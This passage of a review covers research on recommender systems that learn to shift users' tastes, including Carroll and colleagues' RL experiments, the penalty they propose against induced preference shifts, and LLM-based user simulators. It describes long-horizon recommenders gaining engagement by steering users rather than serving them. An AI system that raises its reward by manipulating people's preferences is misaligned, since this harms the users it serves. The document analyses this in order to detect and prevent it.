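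3. Keeping her taste has a value of 0.68. Adopting a taste for 210° has a value of only 0.29, because she would then choose things that she currently finds dull. She keeps her taste with a probability of 98%.

If the whole slate had pointed to 210°, she would have expected to see only 210° items in future. Keeping her taste would then be worth 0.17 and changing it 0.26, so she would change it with 70% probability. As in T-RECS, a recommender can change this user's taste by withholding what she likes. Her exaggerated beliefs make this easier, because a slate only has to be lopsided for her to expect the alternatives to become scarce.

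### A thousand users near 130 degrees

The main experiments follow a cohort of 1,000 users whose initial tastes have a mean of 130° and a standard deviation of 20°. The incentive to steer them comes from β, which varies around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users near a peak choose more consistently and so engage more with the same slate. If a recommender shows every direction equally, average engagement per step under the choice rule is 0.45 for a user at 80° and 0.86 for a user at 270°.

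A recommender could therefore nearly double engagement by moving users from the first peak to the second, without improving its recommendations. The first peak is 50° from where the average user starts, and the second is 140° away. Under random slates, most users' tastes drift towards the first peak. Steering users towards the second is easy to recognise because it moves their tastes in the opposite direction.

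Carroll and colleagues trained two ordinary recommenders with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, a myopic one with a discount factor of 0 and a long-horizon one with a discount factor of 0.99. Both could choose among six slates, each centred on a different direction with a standard deviation of 60°. The long-horizon policy concentrated users' tastes in one small region at the far peak, while the myopic policy pushed users the same way but much less.

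### Learning how tastes change from slates and choices

Carroll and colleagues could draw those conclusions because they had programmed the simulated users. To test whether a company could draw such conclusions from its logs, they trained a Transformer on 7,500 logged histories of ten steps each and kept another 2,500 for testing. They gave the network only the slates and the users' choices.

It works in two stages. From a user's history, it produces a probability distribution over her next taste. The known choice rule then turns that distribution and the next slate into a prediction of what she will choose:

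P(choice) = Σ P(choice | taste, slate) × P(taste | history),

where the sum runs over all possible tastes. Training improves the prediction of choices. The network can improve it only by producing better distributions of tastes, so it learns how tastes change without ever observing one.

To predict the effect of a new recommender, the program estimates the user's taste, has the new recommender pick a slate, simulates her choice, adds the slate and choice to the history, and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected path of her tastes. A second procedure estimates what her tastes would have been if she had used a different recommender from the beginning. It infers her initial taste from her later choices, then simulates forwards with the other recommender.

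The method has to assume the choice rule. Suppose a user picks an item over a neutral one 73% of the time. She may like it strongly and choose erratically (engagement 1, β = 1), or like it mildly and choose consistently (engagement 0.25, β = 4). Both explanations fit her choices between these two items equally well, because the probability depends only on the product of β and engagement. Carroll and colleagues considered learning the choice rule and the changes in taste together, but they expect real people to violate the standard algorithm's assumptions about the user's internal state. They also acknowledge that different distributions of tastes can sometimes predict exactly the same choices. This caused no problems in their tests, probably because they restricted the network to smooth distributions with at most four peaks.

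Carroll and colleagues compared the network with an oracle, an exact statistical estimator given the true rules for how tastes change. On the held-out histories, the network predicted users' next tastes almost as well as the oracle. It did nearly as well with a somewhat wrong choice rule, but larger errors in the rule made its predictions worse. Its estimates of what would have happened under another recommender were less accurate. Encouragingly, its predictions of users' choices also got worse as the choice rule did. A company can check those predictions, so it could use them to find a better rule.

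The network also reproduced how the whole cohort's tastes would spread under random slates. This test was easier than it sounds, because the recommender showed the uniform slate 80% of the time in half of the training histories, so the training data included many users in nearly the same situation. In the other half, the recommender picked slates at random from a wide range. As with Taobao's random search policy, none of these choices depended on users' tastes.

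### Scoring a feed by other tastes

Even a perfect forecast of tastes doesn't say which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad shifts. They instead name a few "safe" ones and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

D = Σ E[x·u_induced − x·u_safe],

where the sum runs over the steps. The first term is the engagement users got from what they consumed, by the tastes they had by then. The second is the engagement the same items would have earned if users had the safe tastes. They use two versions of the safe tastes. One is the user's initial taste. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, the tastes she would have developed under a recommender that shows random slates.

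For example, let the first coordinate of a taste stand for dry journalism and the second for sensational news. A user starts at (0.96, 0.28). Under random slates she would have moved to (0.80, 0.60), but a recommender has moved her to (0.28, 0.96). Her engagement with one item of each kind is:

| Tastes used for scoring | Dry journalism | Sensational news |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.96 | 0.28 |
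| Under random slates | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Induced by the recommender | 0.28 | 0.96 |

She reads the sensational item. Her engagement is 0.96, but the item is worth only 0.28 by her initial taste, so D is 0.68. If we use her taste under random slates as the baseline instead, D is 0.36.

D can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the same user reads the dry item instead, D against her initial taste is 0.28 − 0.96 = −0.68, although her taste has moved just as far. The measure therefore detects a recommender that changes people's tastes and then serves the new ones, but it can miss one that changes their tastes and keeps serving the old ones. A researcher who wants to know how far tastes have moved should also record the angles.

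To train a penalised recommender, Carroll and colleagues subtract both versions of D from engagement. If each has a weight of 1/3, the objective for each step simplifies to

⅓ (x·u_induced + x·u_initial + x·u_random).

The penalised recommender thus maximises the plain average of three scores for the same item, and the tastes it induces count for only a third. In the example, the sensational item has a total of 1.84 across the three rows. If the recommender had left the user at (0.80, 0.60) and shown her the dry item, the total would have been 2.56, despite lower engagement. (One line of the published pseudocode adds D instead of subtracting it, which would reward steering. Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the formula in the text.)

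### What the penalty changed

The first comparison uses the true simulated users for both training and scoring, so errors in the learned model play no part. The scores are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
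| Under random slates | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The paper's headline percentages come from the last row. The long-horizon policy scores 35% lower than the myopic one (6.33 against 9.69), which scores 40% lower than the penalised long-horizon one (9.69 against 16.05). Each score is a sum that gives equal weight to engagement measured against users' current tastes, their initial tastes and the tastes they would have had under a random feed. A 35% lower score therefore does not mean that tastes moved 35% further or that users were 35% worse off.

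The penalised policy was bound to have an advantage on this score because it was trained to maximise it. But the result doesn't depend much on the equal weights. If the two safe rows share the weight not given to current engagement, the penalised policy beats the ordinary long-horizon one unless current engagement gets more than about 73% of the total. The ranking of the two ordinary policies is more sensitive to the weights, and the long-horizon policy overtakes the myopic one once current engagement gets more than about 59%.

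The separate rows are more informative than the sum. Planning ahead raised engagement by 31% over the myopic policy, but what users consumed had slightly negative value overall when measured by their initial tastes. Serving those tastes better could not produce that pattern. When Carroll and colleagues added the penalty and kept the same kind of planner, the engagement gain disappeared. This is good evidence that the gain came from steering, and it is more direct than the evidence from SlateQ, whose published scores leave out users' tastes.

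With the penalty, engagement was 30% lower than under the ordinary long-horizon policy (5.28 versus 7.49), but only 8% lower than under the myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company would not consider a 30% drop slight. The size of the loss depends on which policy the company would otherwise have deployed.

The table has no column for the random recommender, so it doesn't directly show whether the penalised policy is better than choosing slates at random. A rough calculation suggests that it is. A user who stayed at 80° for ten steps of random slates would score about 4.5 by her current taste, about 4.5 by her taste under random slates, and 2.9 by an initial taste of 130°. These scores sum to about 12, compared with 16.05 for the penalised policy.

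### When the preferences are only estimates

A company would have to train and score its recommenders with the learned model. Carroll and colleagues tested how much that matters by repeating the long-horizon experiments with learned users, then scoring every policy both ways:

| Policy | Sum with true tastes | Sum with estimated tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
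| Penalised, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained on learned users | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on learned users | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender trained on a learned model of users. In both pairs, the estimates ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one. This is the paper's strongest result for anyone who hopes to use the method.

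The errors are less reassuring, because the learned model made the steering policies look much safer than they were. It more than doubled the score of the unpenalised policy trained on learned users. Judged by the tastes users would have had under random slates, that policy's recommendations had a true value of −1.83, but the model estimated 1.48, getting even the sign wrong. Its estimate of the same policy's engagement was close, at 6.49 against a true value of 6.40. A company that checked only engagement would have found the model accurate and had no reason to doubt its estimate of the harm.

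A likely explanation is that a steering policy leads users into histories that are rare in the logs, so the model had few examples to learn from. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs from many different recommenders would help, though the model could still learn only the influence that appears in those logs.

### Three objections

Carroll and colleagues agree that a random feed is not neutral. Their ideal baseline is a user who can see and weigh everything in the catalogue, and random slates are a practical substitute that at least removes the recommender's power to select. The substitute works unusually well in their environment because the catalogue covers all directions equally. A random slate is therefore uniform, and cubing a uniform distribution leaves it uniform, so the user's beliefs stay accurate.

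This would no longer hold with an uneven catalogue. If 60% of the articles on a news site were sensational, 60% of a random feed would be too, and under the same rule for beliefs the user would come to expect 77%. Tastes would tend to follow, and the measure would count the result as natural. Publishers could also easily shift a random baseline by publishing more. On some services, a chronological feed or the content people find through search might be a better baseline. The choice determines which changes are attributed to the recommender.

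*The measure penalises beneficial change.* If a recommender gradually introduced someone to difficult music, the change in her taste would probably score badly both by her initial taste and by the taste she would have developed under random slates. In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues reply that they deliberately kept the list of safe shifts short. A large D means that someone should investigate, not that the recommender has done harm, and the penalty is a cautious default for when nobody knows which shifts are good.

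Carroll and colleagues' results show some sign of the problem they foresaw with protecting initial tastes. Under the penalised long-horizon policy, what users consumed scored an average of 6.21 by their initial tastes but only 5.28 by their current ones. If users' tastes had changed for good reasons, they would have been right to complain that the policy favoured their old ones.

*The true users are simulated too.* Carroll and colleagues chose the two peaks, the starting point and the rule for changing tastes, so the usual objection applies that the users' susceptibility was built in. They acknowledge that the results are not guaranteed to hold for real people, whose tastes also depend on beliefs about the world. They argue that estimated preferences can be checked against true ones only in a simulation. The environment is best understood as a test of the estimator and the penalty.

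### Which preferences should count

Two years later the first author returned to the question that the three-part sum had hedged. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process so that a person can have several reward functions, with the system's actions helping to determine which one she has. They then compare eight answers to the question of what a system should maximise:

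| Objective | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Each moment, scored by the person's preferences at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Everything, scored by her final preferences | Ignores any objection she had before the influence |
| Everything, scored by her initial preferences | Can lock her in, or make her miserable later |
| Each moment, scored by the preferences she would have had without the system | Rules out helping her improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
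| Preferences of the moment, with no influence on them allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| The immediate reward alone | Less capable, and can still reward influence |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Only policies that no reachable preferences rate below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The 2022 score adds up the first, third and fourth of these. The 2024 paper itself lists the earlier work under the fourth.

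One of its examples shows why it is dangerous to score each step by the user's preferences at that time. A system can leave Bob alone, which is worth 10 points a step by his original preferences, or show him conspiracy theories, which is worth −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values seeing more at 100 points a step. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Scoring every step by his initial preferences favors leaving him alone, but if Bob already believes the theories when he starts using the system, the same rule reinforces his belief.

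Serving a user's initial preferences can also mean influencing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would urge him to become a poet and to remain one. A system that serves the preferences he would have had without it would do the same, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. In a case like this, both of the 2022 penalties would favour the influence, and only the engagement term would count against it.

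In the hardest example for any formula, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob. The two examples have exactly the same rewards and transitions, so no rule based only on those can give both answers, and someone has to judge which influence is legitimate.

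The last objective in the table tries to avoid that judgement. On the 2022 circle, with random slates standing in for inaction, it would permit very few policies. Users' tastes can reach every direction on the circle, and an item that gains a point under one taste loses a point under the opposite taste, so no policy can beat random slates under one taste without losing to them under another. The only policies that pass are those whose users consume, on average, exactly what a random feed would have given them. Carroll and colleagues concluded in 2024 that designers face a trade-off. They can restrict a system to benefits that no user's past or future self would dispute, which may leave it almost nothing to do, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

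## Simulated users run by language models

In the environment of Carroll and colleagues, a user's taste is an angle that the program stores and a researcher can read. Many newer simulators use a large language model to play the user, whose tastes are then spread across a written description, a record of past items, and what the model learned in training. These simulated users can respond to real films and products by name, but it is harder to tell whether their tastes have changed. Three of these simulators, SUBER, PsyBer-Agent and ContextSim, keep the user's basic tastes fixed. None of the studies that introduced them measured how a long-horizon recommender affected users' preferences.

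### From a persona to a rating

Corecco, Piatti and colleagues, in *SUBER* (2024), built an environment in which a language model rates films or books on behalf of invented people. Each person has a persona, a short written description that the model also helped to produce. One of them is Emily Johnson, a 37-year-old detective who collects compact discs, likes romance and horror, and dislikes action and comedy. One step runs as follows:

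1. The environment picks a user and gives the recommender her description and past ratings.
2. The recommender chooses one item from the whole catalogue.
3. The program writes a prompt containing the persona, a few past ratings and the item's details.
4. The language model returns a rating, which the program extracts from the text.
5. The program adds the rating to the user's history and pays it to the recommender as a reward.

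Some simulators show a slate by listing several items in the prompt, and the language model returns an action such as a click or a page turn.

SUBER can also adjust the ratings. One option adds random noise before storing them, which Corecco and colleagues intend as a simulation of changing interests. The noise follows the same rule whatever the recommender shows, so it is a crude form of exogenous drift. Another option reduces the reward for repetition. If a user has seen an item n times, most recently Δt steps ago, and rates it r, the reward is r × q^(n/Δt), rounded and never below 1. With q = 0.9, a film that she rates 8 and has seen four times earns the recommender a reward of 5 one step after the last viewing, or 7 after four steps. The stored rating remains 8, so repetition lowers the reward without changing the user's recorded opinion.

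### How much of the past reaches the model

A user's history soon becomes too long to fit in the prompt. In SUBER's main tests, the program retrieved only the three past items most similar to the item under consideration. Retrieving the most recent items worked poorly.

As in simulators learned from logs, users can't respond to showings that are missing from the model's input. The program stores a user's full history, but the prompt includes at most three earlier items on a topic, whether she is seeing her sixth or her fiftieth. Unless the ratings or the items themselves reveal the difference, the model cannot distinguish someone new to the topic from someone who has seen it for months.

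Corecco and colleagues tested how well the model used the persona and the retrieved ratings. With two worked examples in the prompt and their own instructions, the language model Mistral 7B scored as follows, where 1 is perfect:

| Check | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings match the genres in the persona | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Generous and harsh personas give high and low ratings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
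| Ratings match past ratings of the same series | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Only the check in the last row tests memory. The researchers filled a user's history with items from a series, such as James Bond films, gave them all high or all low ratings, and asked the model to rate another item in the series. The model usually followed the history, but less reliably than it followed the persona. The checks may differ in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence that a recommender would have difficulty overriding a persona through the history alone.

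The results also depended on how the ratings were written. When the film scale ran from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 9, the score on each of these checks fell to 0.50, about what guessing would produce. Corecco and colleagues attribute the drop to the two ways a language model can split the number 10 into tokens. A real person's taste in films would not change with the scale. Anyone who finds a preference shift in a simulator of this kind should therefore repeat the measurement with a different scale and wording.

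The researchers also had four language models respond to the same ten user-film pairs and asked colleagues to score the responses from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 4.47 and Mistral 7B averaged 3.80. Random ratings with a machine-written explanation still averaged 2.87, so the colleagues evidently gave some credit for a plausible explanation even when the rating was meaningless.

### Recommenders trained on SUBER's users

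Corecco and colleagues trained four reinforcement learning algorithms for 1.6 million steps each. The best, A2C, received an average rating of 7.93, and 49% of its recommendations matched users' preferred genres. The worst, DQN, received an average of 6.79, and 42% of its recommendations matched. DQN also scored zero for personalisation, which suggests that it recommended the same films to everybody. If so, a single list of widely liked films achieved 86% of A2C's average rating, and a recommender may gain little by changing individual users' tastes.

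The training could in principle have rewarded some influence on users. A recommender might show the best Bond film first so that a high rating in the user's history raises the ratings of later ones. But the researchers did not compare users' ratings of a fixed set of films before and after training. They describe their users as static and leave changing interests to future work.

### PsyBer-Agent: three states outside the prompt

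Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, store part of the user state as numbers instead of text. Their simulator, published in October 2026, tracks cognitive reserve (C), emotional satisfaction (E) and self-congruence (S), which is how well the user's consumption fits her self-image. After each item, the program updates them:

- C becomes C + 0.35(A − F)
- E becomes 0.65E + 0.35E*
- S becomes 0.65S + 0.35S*

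It then clips every value to the range 0 to 1. A is the average of the item's novelty and its mismatch with the user's profile. F is the average of the mental effort the item requires and its similarity to recent items. E* is the average of the item's fit with the user's profile, that fit multiplied by novelty, and the item's popularity. S* is the fit minus a penalty that applies when the item suits the user's recent habits better than their long-term ones.

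Suppose a user starts with C at 0.6 and both E and S at 0.5. She consumes either a familiar item that suits her (fit 0.8, novelty 0.1) or a new one that doesn't (fit 0.2, novelty 0.9). Both require an effort of 0.3 and have a popularity of 0.7, and neither incurs the penalty. If similarity to recent items is 0.9 for the familiar item and 0.1 for the new one, the states become:

| | C | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|
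| Before | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the familiar item | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| After the new item | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Four familiar items in a row would reduce her reserve to zero, and an item that doesn't suit her restores it. Zhang and colleagues present the formulas as modelling choices inspired by psychology, not as established laws.

Satisfaction and self-congruence also fade too quickly to represent months of use. Only 12% of an item's direct effect on either state remains after five more items, and about 1% after ten. These states can show that a user is having a bad session, but not that a service has gradually worn her down.

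The user's tastes are stored separately, in one vector for her profile, one for her long-term preferences and one for her recent preferences. The program calculates all three before the simulation begins and never updates them, so even her "recent" preferences would stay the same if she watched celebrity gossip for a hundred steps. The program does add the items she consumes to a memory of limited size, which determines what counts as novel. Once the memory is full, each new item replaces the oldest one, so an item she has seen before can count as novel again.

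### Matching simulated users to real clicks

Logs show what people clicked, but not how tired or satisfied they were. Zhang and colleagues therefore infer each real person's sequence of states by running their clicks through the update rules. They then match this sequence with one from a simulated user, even if the two differ in length.

The matching method, unbalanced Gromov–Wasserstein transport, compares distances within one sequence with distances within the other. If the simulated user's state changed a lot between two steps, the method tends to pair those steps with clicks on items that are very different from each other. It can match one step to several clicks and leave some steps partly unmatched.

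The matches then become training data for a small neural network that chooses actions. Suppose a simulated step matches a real click on film X with a weight of 60% and a real click on film Y with a weight of 40%. If the slate contains X but not Y, the network learns to click X 60% of the time and skip 40% of the time. Some simulated skips therefore happen because an item was missing from the slate rather than because the user lacked interest.

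The language model is meant to take over when the network's prediction is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report that this happens in about 0.6% of decisions, but their large runs used around 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per simulated user, which seems too many for so few calls. It is therefore unclear how much of the simulated users' behavior comes from the fitted network and how much from the language model.

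A good match doesn't show that the inferred states are real, because the same formulas produced both sequences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their long-run test illustrates it. Compared with a short run, the simulator's main performance score was 19% lower when users took 50 steps and 55% lower when they took 100, even though the error in the matched states fell from 0.064 to 0.001 over the same range.

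Results from short runs were better in one test but poor in another. In a ten-round comparison with 500 real people, simulated users clicked 29.6% of what they saw and real users clicked 30.0%. The simulated rate fell to 27.8% without memory and to 25.0% without memory or a profile. But when Zhang and colleagues replayed logged situations for ten decisions per user, the simulator chose the same action as the real person only 27.5% of the time, and its click rate was off by 41 percentage points.

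That was still the best result among five simulators. DyTA4Rec, a 2025 simulator by Wanyan and colleagues that models how preferences change over time, came second. It chose the right action 25.4% of the time. The test stopped after ten decisions whatever the user's state, so it shows little about how DyTA4Rec's users would change over a longer period.

PsyBer-Agent's own users can't leave early either. They can click an item or turn the page, and the prompt forbids turning the page twice in a row. A recommender rewarded for clicks would therefore lose little by exhausting them.

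### ContextSim: visits in the course of a day

*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, April 2026) introduced ContextSim, which simulates the circumstances in which people use a recommender. A language model writes a daily schedule for each simulated user, including where she is, what she needs, her mood and her budget. When she opens the service, the model estimates her fatigue, curiosity and boredom, then picks an action, which may be to exit.

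The simulated user's persona stays fixed. One memory records what the user has done, and another records feelings such as fatigue and satisfaction. After each action, the language model also writes a short reflection on the user's decision and any tastes it expressed. A reflection such as "I'm getting into jazz" could influence later choices, but it would be text stored in a memory rather than a measured preference.

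One version of ContextSim generates the schedule as the simulation proceeds, while the other simulates 30 days in advance and adds a short summary to the persona. Bougie and colleagues warn that the summary can blur brief changes, such as tiredness late at night. If a user is usually tired when she opens the app, the summary may make her tired on a free Saturday afternoon too. Yet GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the two versions about equally human-like, at 4.60 out of 5 with the summary and 4.58 without it for films. A test of whether behaviour looks human may therefore miss this loss of information about a user's state.

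*The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) describes a similar problem in recommenders that run on language models, where outdated memories can distort later rankings and faulty summaries can distort user profiles. If both the recommender and the simulated user have such memories, a researcher has to save both sets to find out which one changed.

Simulated users also inherit preferences from the language model that appear in neither their persona nor their memory. When Bougie and colleagues replaced the brand name Neutrogena with the invented name Neutrovia and left everything else the same, a product's likes after ten steps fell from 468 to 332. A recommender trained on these users might learn to exploit the model's familiarity with famous brands, which would raise likes without changing the users.

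ContextSim has unusually good evidence from real services. Across 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform, its predictions correlated better with real engagement than those of the other simulators tested. When Bougie and colleagues used it to choose settings for a live recommender, the average viewing ratio rose from 0.521 to 0.589, compared with 0.535 for settings chosen by a standard offline score. These results support using ContextSim to compare fixed recommenders. Bougie and colleagues suggest that longer simulations may need preferences that evolve and persist, especially for training recommenders that influence users over time.

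### Persona, memory and preference

The three simulators divide the user state as follows:

| Simulator | Fixed | Recommendations can change | How a session ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBER | Persona | Stored ratings | No leaving rule in the main description |
| PsyBer-Agent | Profile and preference vectors | Three states, list of past items | After a set number of steps |
| ContextSim | Persona | Records, feelings, written reflections | The model chooses to exit |

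If the prompt says only that a simulated user has a mild interest in topic B, recommending B a thousand times has no effect on her. Adding a memory of her past ratings to the prompt may change her answers, but the reason is unclear. The model may treat five high ratings for B as evidence that she always liked it, as with KuaiSim's encoded history, or it may continue the pattern in the prompt. In either case, deleting the ratings would undo the change.

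An explicit preference variable would remove much of this ambiguity. The program could store the simulated user's liking for B as 0.3, raise it after each showing and include the current value in the prompt. A researcher could then read the number, freeze it or reset it. The researcher would still need to check the simulated user's choices, because a language model given a liking of 0.8 for B won't necessarily click on it 80% of the time. A safer design would let an ordinary choice model make the decision and use the language model only to describe items or explain choices.

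All three simulators partly meet the first of the four conditions for revealing a manipulation incentive, because recommendations can change users' memories or temporary states. It is unknown whether those changes raise total reward. Only Corecco and colleagues trained recommenders with reinforcement learning, and none of the studies compared users' preferences under such a recommender with a baseline.

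Computing time and cost may be one reason. Bougie and colleagues estimate that 1,000 interactions take 1.3 hours on four graphics processors. At that rate, the 1.6 million steps that SUBER used to train each recommender would take about 87 days. PsyBer-Agent is much faster, simulating about four users a second in large runs. If each user makes 20 decisions, 1.6 million steps would take five or six hours and cost around $360.

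PsyBer-Agent would therefore be a practical starting point for a test. A researcher could train one recommender while the profile vector moves 5% of the way towards each clicked item, as users' interests do in SARDINE, and a second with the profile fixed. Under the existing formulas, if an item's fit rose from 0.2 to 0.6 and its novelty stayed at 0.5, the target for satisfaction would rise by 0.2 and the target for self-congruence by 0.4. But the item would add 0.07 less to cognitive reserve, because it would be less of a mismatch. To find out whether the shift earned more clicks, the researcher would have to run a policy that always steers the user.
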